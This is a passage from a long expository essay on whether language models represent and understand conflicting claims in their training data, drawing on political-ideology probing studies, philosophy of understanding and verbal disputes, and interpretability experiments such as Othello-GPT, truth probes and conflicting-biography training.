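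Part of this result comes from the names alone. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 2 and two newer models and got correlations of 0.83 to 0.88. Nourji then asked the models only to spell each lawmaker's name backwards, and the probes still reached 0.68 to 0.77. This is good evidence that the models link people to their politics, but it weakens the case that they simulate a point of view. For members of the European Parliament, the correlations were 0.42 to 0.67, possibly because English training text mentions them less often. According to Nourji, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that the liberal–conservative direction helped detect bias but did not help simulate how people vote.

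A single left-right scale also describes people's political beliefs crudely. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which people call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. In one Llama model, they found that activations for right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about liberty. They then learned separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight models.

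Simulating voters has worked better elsewhere. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models descriptions of Czech survey respondents based on ten traits, such as age, income and district, and asked for the probability that each respondent would vote for each party. The sum of these probabilities, with more weight on likely voters, came close to the official result of the 2021 election. This calculation is the latent-source sum, with the researchers supplying the sources. However, the models' training data extended past the election, so some models may have learned the result directly.

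Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used the text of 190,491 tweets from members of Congress instead of prompting with politicians' names. Given one Republican tweet and one Democratic tweet, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored the Republican one higher about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many tweets have no political content, but the model's activations seem to contain more information about the author than its answers do.

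Pushing the activations towards the Republican side made the model complete "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers", followed by an invented quotation from a real Republican congressman. Pushing them the other way produced a completion about a fairer and more effective health system. The direction evidently carries some information about who would make the claim, but pushing along it doesn't always produce the expected side's view. When the prompt was about repealing Obamacare, the Republican push produced a list of medical charities opposed to repeal.

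Inferring a source from a few words is easiest to see in a model before developers turn it into a chatbot. In *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), the untuned version of the same model completes "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, and uses "we" when continuing a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union. The chatbot version describes each organisation from the outside and lists its positions. Across 84 prompts, the range of scores along the partisan direction was more than four times as wide in the untuned version as in the chatbot. Tam trained the probe on the chatbot version, so the untuned model's scores may not have the same political meaning. But steering still works on the chatbot, which suggests that the later training left the partisan structure in place.

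Taking a side can change much more than one direction in a model's activations. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". Without such an instruction, how liberal a word was in the main model's activations was almost uncorrelated with how good it was (0.02). With the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and with the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were also nearer "good" (0.79). The researchers also trained simple word models separately on liberal and conservative text. The differences between those models resembled the differences between the personas (an average correlation of 0.64), so a one-line instruction had changed the activations somewhat as if the model had been trained only on one side's writing.

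The personas even changed which claims the activations represented as true. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a probe on uncontroversial statements, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is science fiction or a romantic comedy, then applied it to disputed claims that liberals tend to accept. The probe's median probability that these claims were true was 86% with no instruction, 98% for the liberal persona, and well below 50% for the conservative one. Its ratings of ordinary facts stayed accurate for both personas. So the personas' activations differ mainly on subjects where real liberals and conservatives disagree.

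### Imitating both sides without comparing them

All of this could be true of a model that doesn't represent the disagreement itself. British writers use "lift" and American writers use "elevator" without disagreeing about any fact. A model that infers the author's country will switch between these words just as it switches between Marconi and Popov, and the latent-source formula treats the two cases identically. Nothing in the formula compares one source's answer with another's or indicates that if Popov was first, Marconi wasn't.

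Most of the experiments leave this possibility open. Andreas's network would presumably have done as well if set A had been about cats and set B about volcanoes, since it only had to learn which statements go together. Kozlowski and colleagues got opposite ratings of the same claim from separate runs with separate instructions, so the model never had to compare the two ratings. The arithmetic network comes closer to ruling the possibility out because it held both answers at once, but it could do that without representing that only one can be right. A chatbot's habit of presenting both sides is weak evidence too, because in Tam's comparison the chatbot also opened its advice on cooking a steak by calling it "a matter of personal preference".

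Defenders can reply that opponents write about each other. A Russian encyclopaedia that credits Popov with inventing radio may well explain why other countries credit Marconi. To predict that passage, a model needs some representation of the rival claim and of the author's objection to it, so a model that represents either camp well enough would also represent their disagreement. This is plausible for famous disputes, but those also have the most commentary for a model to copy. The reply doesn't cover sources whose writers didn't know they contradicted each other, like the Wikipedia pages on the duchy of Châtellerault.

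To answer the objection, researchers would need to find a signal that tracks incompatibility and isn't tied to either side. They could train a probe to separate pairs like Marconi and Popov from pairs like "lift" and "elevator", where the sources differ just as reliably but don't disagree. They could then test the probe on new subjects. The two kinds of pair would need similar probabilities, or the probe might only be measuring uncertainty. If the probe worked, the researchers could remove the signal from the activations. A model that had been using the signal should still imitate each camp well, but should stop treating evidence for Popov as evidence against Marconi.

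Researchers could invent a dispute to make sure a model isn't copying existing commentary about it. Suppose they train a model on documents by two fictional schools of historians, one dating a bridge to 1840 and the other to 1860, and no document mentions that the schools disagree. They then tell the model that the first school's main piece of evidence is a forgery. A model that can only imitate the two schools would not be especially likely to predict that the second school will welcome the news.

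## The view that understanding comes in degrees

A model that could only imitate the two schools of historians would still have learned which school gives which date, and anyone who studied the bridge would need to know that too. Some philosophers therefore ask which parts of understanding a model has, and think it's a mistake to ask whether it understands or not. Asking this about a dispute requires a list of what understanding a dispute involves, and most of the material for that list comes from work on how people understand things.

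### What understanding adds to true belief

A person can believe the truth about something without understanding it. As Grimm argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), a driver whose dashboard gauges have all stopped working may learn from a mechanic that the cause is a bad ignition switch. The driver has good reason to believe this but no idea how a switch could do it. The mechanic can add more details, and the driver can accept each one without seeing how they fit together.

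Many philosophers think the driver lacks a grasp of connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives Jonathan Kvanvig's version, in which understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. Catherine Elgin emphasises what this grasp lets people do, such as draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen.

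Kvanvig also requires the beliefs involved to be true, whereas Elgin thinks that simplifications that aren't strictly true can sometimes produce understanding. Kvanvig's condition seems right for understanding a dispute, as long as it covers only beliefs about the dispute itself. Someone who thinks that Italians credit Popov with inventing radio doesn't understand the dispute over who invented it. But she can understand the dispute without knowing who is right, and there may be no single right answer if the dispute is partly about what a word means.

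Philosophers also disagree about where the connections are. Kvanvig says they hold between the contents of a person's beliefs, but others say they are relations in the world, such as causes. Kvanvig's version is easier for a model trained on text to satisfy, because text might teach relations between sentences, as even Bender and Koller concede.

Alison Hills (2016) treats understanding why something is so as grasping the connection between a reason and a conclusion, and she breaks that grasp down into abilities. Someone can accept, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, with only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. Hills thinks that a person who understands can explain the relation in her own words, work out the conclusion from the reason, and do the same for a similar case with different details. People can have some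 of these abilities without the others, so on this account partial understanding is ordinary.

Grimm uses a related idea from the philosopher James Woodward, that grasping a connection means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. By that test even the driver understands a little, since he can infer that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good. A reviewer made this point to Grimm, who was sympathetic to it.

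### Right answers by luck

Knowledge normally excludes luck, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding does. Kvanvig imagines someone who picks up an accurate history of the Comanches when most of the books within reach are full of errors. He thinks the reader understands why the Comanches dominated the southern plains but doesn't know why, because she could easily have picked up an inaccurate book.

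Grimm replies that a reader has either both knowledge and understanding or neither. The reader has neither if a book's author invented everything and happened to be right, but we tend to credit the reader with both if the author was a real expert. Grimm borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick one of six books at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book gives Vienna, and most people would say that the child who picked it knows the capital. But we would be much less inclined to say so if that child had already read twenty books of falsehoods about world capitals and believed all of them.

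Hills and Duncan Pritchard take a middle position. They think a reader can gain understanding from a good source surrounded by bad ones, but not from a source that is right by accident. In *Knowledge and understanding* (2014), Pritchard also argues that someone can have the relevant knowledge without understanding, and treats understanding as a cognitive achievement.

A language model is more like a child who reads all six books. Suppose the model favours Vienna only because its corpus happened to contain more copies of the accurate book. Grimm would presumably deny that it knows the capital, since with a different mix of copies it would have favoured Belgrade. So even when a model's answer is correct, there is reason to ask whether it keeps track of where claims come from.

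### Disputes about words

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if the parties disagree about the sentence wholly because they disagree about what some expression in it means. If that is only part of the reason, the dispute is partly verbal. He illustrates this with a story William James told in 1907. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man has gone round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. The man has passed to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but he has never been behind it.

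Chalmers suggests a way to test whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of their original argument. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was probably verbal. When the argument is about what something is, it can help to replace the banned word with numbered versions of it.

The dispute over whether Marconi or Popov invented radio is partly verbal, because "invented" can mean "held the first patent on" or "was first to send a message by". Supporters of both men could agree that Marconi held the first patent, which would end any argument that depended on using the word in different senses. But they might still disagree about who sent the first message. According to some Russian accounts, Popov transmitted the words "Heinrich Hertz" in March 1896, a few months before Marconi applied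 for his patent. Those accounts rest largely on recollections written down decades later, and some historians doubt them.

How much the dispute over whether "Popov invented radio" is true is about words depends on who is arguing. Two people who agree about every event of 1895 and 1896 can still have this dispute, but then they disagree only about the meaning of "invented". If instead one of them believes the story about the message and the other doesn't, they also disagree about a fact. A model that always replied "it depends what you mean by *invented*" would be right about the first pair and partly wrong about the second.

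Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to imply that the parties should declare it over. Chalmers allows for exceptions, because what counts as murder or torture has serious consequences even when everyone agrees about what happened. What counts as inventing radio matters less, but it still affects national reputations.

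### Disagreements of different kinds

MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, points out that two people only appear to disagree if one says "I am cold" and the other says "I am not cold". If they differ over whether licorice is tasty, neither can accept the other's claim without changing their own view, and each thinks the other is wrong. MacFarlane counts this as disagreement, though of a weaker kind than one about the age of the earth. People settle the earth's age by finding new facts, but a dispute about taste ends, if at all, when someone's tastes change.

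MacFarlane also distinguishes the activity of disagreeing from the state of disagreement. He has given up arguing with a neighbour about climate change, but they still disagree. According to *Interworld Disagreement*, people who don't know of each other can also be in a state of disagreement. Many training-data conflicts are probably like this, including the one over the duchy of Châtellerault.

### Four requirements for understanding a dispute

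These accounts suggest that someone who understands a dispute should be able to do four things. Each can be turned into a test question about radio.

**Seeing that the claims conflict.** This is the most basic of the connections Kvanvig describes, and the example of the two people who feel different temperatures shows that opposite wording doesn't always make claims conflict. "Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895" and "Marconi held the first patent" support rival claims about who invented radio, but both can be true. "Popov sent the first radio message" and "Marconi sent the first radio message" can't both be true. One could test a model by asking whether both sentences in each pair could be true. A model that had learned only that Popov and Marconi are rivals would probably call both pairs contradictory.

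**Knowing who holds each claim.** Disagreements are between people, so Chalmers's test can't start until someone has identified the parties. A suitable question is: "A textbook says that Marconi's patent came a year too late. Whom does its author probably credit, and where was it probably published?" The best answer is Popov and Russia, since Popov gave his demonstration in 1895. The question leaves out Popov's name so that a model can't answer just by continuing a familiar phrase.

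**Knowing why they differ.** Hills and Grimm would expect more here than a memorized explanation. The two sides mean different things by "invent", they may judge the evidence about March 1896 differently, and some of them have national loyalties. One could ask: "Suppose everyone agreed that inventing a device means holding the first patent on it. What would Popov's and Marconi's supporters still disagree about?" They might still disagree about whether Popov sent the message, though the answer would no longer affect who counts as the inventor. Many articles mention that "invent" is ambiguous, but probably few answer this question.

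**Knowing what would settle the matter.** What would settle a disagreement depends on its kind, as MacFarlane's comparison of licorice with the age of the earth shows. A test could describe a newly discovered letter, posted the day after the meeting in March 1896, in which a member of the audience mentions Popov's message, and ask how much the letter would settle. If genuine, it would strengthen Popov's claim to the first message but make no difference to someone who thinks inventing means patenting. A model would miss the letter's value as evidence if it treated the whole dispute as a matter of opinion, and would overstate what the letter settles if it treated the dispute as purely factual.

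A model could meet any of these requirements partly, and not necessarily in this order. A model that imitates each camp but never compares them should do well on the textbook question but could still fail on the pairs of sentences. Researchers would therefore learn more from separate scores than from a total. They would also need versions of the tests about invented disputes, such as the one between the two schools of historians.

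It would be fair to ask people the same questions. The Stanford entry describes work by the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals move a bicycle, when their understanding is badly wrong. Many people who can name the inventor of radio would presumably struggle with the letter.

### Concepts and facts inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models can have some kinds of understanding without having all of them. Like Kvanvig, they hold that understanding consists in grasping connections. They look for evidence of it in mechanistic interpretability research, which studies a network's weights and activations to identify the steps of its computation. They describe three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

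The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature, meaning a direction in a model's activations, that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge's name, to phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, and only the bridge itself produced the strongest activations. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz give this experiment a lot of weight because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

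Features are hard to find because a layer can represent more of them than it has activations, which it does by letting their directions overlap. The overlap works because a given text involves only a few features at once. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate whether those units match the features the model uses.

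A model probably needs this tier of understanding to detect a conflict between sources in different languages. For example, English sources often credit Marconi with inventing radio, while Russian sources often credit Popov. If the model's activations for "the inventor of radio" had nothing in common with its activations for the Russian equivalent, it would treat the two names as answers to unrelated questions.

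The next tier is state-of-the-world understanding, which connects concepts to form facts. Much of this seems to happen in the part of each layer that processes each token separately. In a simplified case described by Beckmann and Queloz, when the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, the weights add features for "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". Weights can also suppress a feature, such as the one for Los Angeles. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a date might block a fact in the same way, so that a feature for the year 1900 would stop the model from placing the bridge in San Francisco, because it didn't exist yet. They knew of no test of this idea. If it is right, a model could store both Argentina and Spain as football champions, each with its own dates, without the two answers conflicting.

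A model can also keep track of facts that change. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the board or the rules. In Othello, one move can flip many of the opponent's discs. The model's developers excluded all games with one particular opening, about a quarter of possible games, from its training data, and it still made legal moves in those games. Researchers at first needed a more complicated probe to read the board from the model's activations. Probes that used only a weighted sum of the activations later read all 64 squares almost perfectly, when they classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. When researchers changed a disc in the activations, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Near the end of a game, it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board,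 perhaps because simpler rules were good enough.

Othello-GPT's evidence never conflicts, however, because every list of moves leads to exactly one board. To represent the dispute over who invented radio, a model would need something like two boards, each labelled with the people who think it is the real one. It might store those labels as ordinary facts, since "Russian sources credit Popov" has the same form as "the bridge is in San Francisco". That would help it identify who holds each claim, but wouldn't by itself enable it to recognise that the claims conflict.

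### One rule in place of many facts

The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model replaces a long list of facts with a rule that generates them. The best example comes from a tiny network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn of 113 plus 13 more. The network trained on part of the addition table, and at first it memorised those sums and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it became almost perfect on sums outside its training set.

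Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turned each number into an angle, added the angles for the two numbers *a* and *b*, and gave each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the angles go round the circle. The cosine has its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, though, the answers on either side get 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. Larger values of *k* separate neighbouring answers better but give high scores to some distant wrong ones. The network combined five values, and only the correct answer scored highly on all of them. It found this method only when training also penalised large weights, which made a compact rule cheaper than a memorised table.

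The equivalent for disputes would be a general rule that two people can't both have been the first to do the same thing. A model with this rule could apply it to radio, the aeroplane and inventions absent from its training data. With a similar rule for dates, it could infer that the duchy of Châtellerault can't have been created in two years. A model without such rules would need to learn each conflict separately and would miss any that nobody had pointed out.

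Beckmann and Queloz say that the clock network's mechanism meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, which seems generous. The network can solve new sums, which is one of the abilities Hills asks for, but it can't follow an explanation or give one. It would also fail Woodward's test if asked what 55 + 71 would be on a clock with 114 hours, because it can't take that question as input. It has learned a principle, which is an important part of understanding, but it can't do most of what a person who understood clock arithmetic could do with that principle.

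### Many mechanisms at once

Higher tiers don't replace lower ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and range from memorised text to general rules. For example, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92, while others compute that it ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5. Together they produce 95. When the same model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words about sport raise the scores of both basketball and football, while the name raises basketball's score and lowers those of the alternatives.

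A model could produce an answer about radio in the same way if the words "invented radio" made all three names more likely and a mention of St Petersburg separately made Popov more likely.

A worse mechanism can also override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit, or small group of components that work together, that correctly processes the logical form of simple arguments. But other mechanisms respond to an argument's content, and they often outweigh the circuit. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions." Similarly, a model might have a sound mechanism for recognising incompatible claims and still answer "Marconi" with great confidence because the name is so common.

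There is some evidence that memorised material and general abilities depend partly on different weights. Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that matter only for a few particular inputs and removed them. The models became worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but they largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in the prompt. Researchers could test for copied commentary by removing those weights and checking whether a model still passes the four kinds of test question. But this would also remove many facts, so the prompt would have to describe the dispute. The experiment would then measure how the model handles conflicts in general and provide less evidence about conflicts in the training data.

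Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but reply that people can also notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They think this is why we trust people who understand something, and that good answers alone don't justify the same trust in a model. This is a good description of scientists at their best, but perhaps not of most people arguing about a fact such as who invented radio.

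### Is the right behaviour enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended interpretationism, a view on which good answers count for much more. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. We predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett thought that if this works well enough, there is no further question about whether the program really has beliefs. He expected researchers to find internal states they could call representations, but he thought attributing beliefs came first and didn't depend on finding them. His view allows for degrees, since the method predicts far more of what a person does than of what a thermostat does.

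The classic objection comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence, so the right behaviour can't be enough for intelligence. Dennett replied that nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that copes with open-ended conversation must therefore use a more compact method. This is a good reply to the lookup table, but it doesn't help much against a large collection of shortcuts, which would easily fit inside a modern model.

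A model might answer the four kinds of question with 95% accuracy, for disputes about inventions, wars and medicine, but use a separate set of shortcuts for each subject, with nothing in common between them. Dennett would probably say that the model understands these disputes, because we can predict its answers by assuming that it does. Beckmann and Queloz would say that its score doesn't show understanding, and that its mechanisms belong near the bottom of their hierarchy.

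Another model might get only 55% even though it contains a circuit that responds whenever two claims can't both be true, whatever the subject, because stronger habits usually override the circuit. Beckmann and Queloz could say that this model has a mechanism for principled understanding and still warn people not to trust its answers. Dennett would give the model little credit for understanding, because the circuit hardly affects its behaviour. Searle would say that neither model understands anything.

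Harder questions would bring the two sides closer together. A model that relies on shortcuts for inventions, wars and medicine should do badly on a dispute about chess or cookery. Dennett's standard covers what a system would do as well as what it has done, so this weakness would count against the model even if nobody had tested it. Interpretationists therefore have a reason to look inside a model, since its mechanisms help predict how it will behave in new situations. The two sides would still disagree about a model whose shortcuts covered every subject anyone could think of.

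They would also disagree about a model that credits Marconi in some conversations and Popov in others. One could describe it as a single speaker who can't decide, or as something that plays two characters. If both descriptions predicted its behaviour equally well, Dennett would say there was nothing more to find out. Someone who requires the right internal structure would want to know whether the model's activations contain both answers when it gives one of them, and whether anything there marks the two as incompatible.

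## Whether the conflict itself is represented, or only the rival answers

It is much easier to show that a model's activations contain both answers than to show that anything marks them as incompatible. Hardly anyone has looked directly for a signal of incompatibility that also affects the model's behavior. Several groups have come close, but with methods that can mislead.

### What a probe result needs

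A probe can do well by learning the task itself, without reading much from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which label. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is only 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo.

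The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

For contested questions, a similar control would attach "contested" and "settled" to names at random, so that Marconi might count as settled and Edison as contested. If a probe learned those labels nearly as well as the real ones, it would be memorising names. But a probe can pass this test and still use a shortcut if, for example, contested questions are longer than settled ones or more often about the nineteenth century. Random labels don't follow such patterns, so the control would stay near chance even if the probe relied on them. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels for a simple yes-or-no task scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while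 probes trained on the real labels reached nearly 100%. That result rules out memorisation, but to rule out shortcuts, researchers also have to match the two groups of questions for length, topic and fame.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation only makes sense if some pattern in the activations represents parts of speech and misrepresented that word.

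A conflict signal should make mistakes of this kind too. It might switch on for "Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895" and "Marconi held the first patent", which can both be true. If the model then treated the two sentences as contradictory, and stopped when a researcher switched the signal off, that would be strong evidence that the signal represents conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. Even if the definition leaves it out, a predictable error is still useful evidence because it is unlikely to happen by accident.

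It is also hard to test whether the model uses the direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs it. The model may do no worse after the removal because the same information survives in other directions, where a new probe could find it.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, all of which they treat as matters of degree. The state should be accurate about things the model has probably learned. It should be coherent, so that high confidence in a claim goes with low confidence in its negation. It should also be uniform, meaning that it works the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. Uniformity is probably the hardest requirement to meet for conflicts, since a signal that appears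 for inventors but not for dukes would look more like a fact about inventors than a representation of conflict.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Much of this caution comes from failed attempts to use probes to read a model's beliefs from its activations. If these probes worked on disputed claims, a researcher could check whether a model scores "Marconi invented radio" and "Popov invented radio" as both true, both false, or one of each. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and got good results even on subjects left out of the probes' training.

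Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. On scientific facts, the best one was 83% accurate. When they negated some of the statements (for example, "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Training new probes on the original versions of those facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies, raised it to only 53%.

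A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 17%, because it would get the negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right. So the actual probe wasn't just recognising familiar combinations of words. It wasn't tracking truth either, and Levinstein and Herrmann think it had learned some other feature that happened to correlate with truth in the training statements.

The problem with negation seems fixable. *Truth is universal* addresses it with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, and more capable models seem to have more consistent truth directions. Disputes pose a harder problem, because probes need training statements whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that for such statements, "true", "believed by most Westerners" and "easy to verify online" nearly always coincide, so a probe could have learned any of them.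 They exclude sentences like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from test sets for this reason. Another group trained probes without labels by requiring the scores of a statement and its negation to add up to one, but this doesn't help much, because what most people believe also satisfies that condition, at least roughly.

On a contested question, a popular claim may not be true. A probe score of 0.8 for "Marconi invented radio" could mean that the model represents the claim as probably true, or only that most writers in its training data think it is. Kozlowski and colleagues' probe rated political claims differently depending on the persona, so it may have been measuring something like popularity.

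A more promising approach is to test whether changing the model's rating of one claim changes its rating of another. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used pairs such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet", along with pairs that contradict each other. They moved the activations for the first sentence along the truth direction and measured where the second sentence then fell along it. Their results, from models with 7 to 13 billion weights, suggest that the direction helps carry inferences from one sentence to the next.

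This is close to the evidence a sceptic would want. If lowering a model's rating of "Popov sent the first radio message" reliably raised its rating of "Marconi sent the first radio message", but didn't change its rating of "Popov demonstrated a receiver", that would be hard to explain unless something linked the two rival claims. But Schouten and colleagues also found that contexts that shouldn't have mattered, including unrelated sentences, often shifted the ratings, so such an experiment would need many irrelevant pairs for comparison. Their sentences were all in the prompt, so the result may not apply to conflicts between training texts.

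### Biographies that disagree about a university

Pham and colleagues put the conflict in the training data. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people whose names don't appear in the text GPT-2 learned from. Half the people have one biography, and the other half have two that disagree about either a university or an employer. For example, one biography sends Niels Cavalli to the University of Ukopnwm and the other to the University of Ohfgrgr. The nonsense names make it very unlikely that a model had already learned anything about these places.

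Pham and colleagues further trained one copy of a model on all 3,000 biographies and another copy on the same set without the contradictory versions. They did this with GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B, all small models (1 to 4 billion weights). The comparison between the two copies is the experiment's best feature because both start from the same weights and learn about the same people.

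They then gave both copies of GPT-2 XL the beginning of a biography, up to the words "University of", and applied the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction, as though that layer were the last. They measured how spread out each prediction was by its entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. Entropy fell in both copies through the middle layers, then diverged at layer 40 of 48. The copy without contradictions became almost certain, while entropy in the other rose towards 1. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of two equally likely answers.

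Pham and colleagues conclude that the model commits to a prediction early and encounters the conflicting knowledge only in the last few layers. The other three models showed a similar pattern. The results show where the second university starts to affect the prediction, but the low entropy before that point is harder to interpret, because the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers and a provisional prediction can give high probability to a token that is neither university.

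Next, they tried to change the answers. In cases where the trained model gave the university from the contradictory biography, they replaced some of its activations with those from the copy that had never seen that biography. In one version they replaced the output of a whole attention layer, and in another only the outputs of the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched. For the shared heads, they used the same set for every person or question.

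| Model | One layer: invented | One layer: real | 30 heads: invented | 30 heads: real | Shared heads: invented | Shared heads: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 68.1 | 47.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 80.5 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 97.8 | 61.1 | 33.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 14.2 |

The columns marked "real" use facts about real people and things from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024). These conflicts are also partly artificial, because Pham and colleagues made them by swapping a rival answer into a genuine passage. The intervention had a weaker effect on them in every model, probably because both answers had already appeared many times in the models' earlier training text, which nobody controlled.

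Amplifying heads worked better than replacing them. The researchers ran the model a second time and amplified the 30 heads behind the wanted answer fivefold. This switched 84% to 99% of answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of answers about real facts.

In Llama 3.2 1B, switching off all 30 heads that supported the unwanted answer, one of two universities, changed 43% of answers about invented people. Switching off only the seven or eight of those heads that didn't also support the other university changed 84%. So the two answers seem to depend partly on different heads, and removing one answer's heads lets the model give the other. For real facts, fewer heads supported only one answer, and switching off only those was slightly less effective than switching off the full set.

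This looks much like the sceptic's picture of rival answers with different strengths, and Pham and colleagues interpret it that way. They looked for a circuit shared by all the conflicts by selecting heads that were among the top contributors to either answer for at least half of the 1,000 people. Replacing those heads had much less effect than replacing heads chosen separately for each person, especially on real facts. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two answers and that the stronger signal determines the output.

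They note that the search doesn't rule out a shared circuit. It was coarse, and it left out the parts of each layer that process tokens separately, where earlier work has found stored facts. A more basic limitation is that they selected heads by how much each one raised the probability of a particular university. A head that responded to the conflict between the two answers might raise neither probability, so the search would miss it. The search found no common mechanism for producing the answers, but it couldn't have shown whether any component responds to their incompatibility.

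It isn't clear that all the biographies are incompatible, because people sometimes attend two universities. A reader of both accounts of Niels Cavalli might conclude that he studied economics at one and finance at the other. Different birthplaces would have been better, because a person can have only one. It would also have helped to include people with two degrees, with each biography mentioning one. If the entropy for those people also rose at layer 40, that would suggest the rise comes from having two available answers and has nothing to do with contradiction.

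People with a conflict in this dataset also have twice as many biographies as everyone else. A probe for conflict could therefore succeed by detecting how often someone appeared in training, or even when, if activations carry traces of training order. Giving everyone else two consistent biographies would mostly fix this.

### Presidents who have left office

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts that arise when the world changes. They collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person succeeded another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. They tested four models without chatbot training, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

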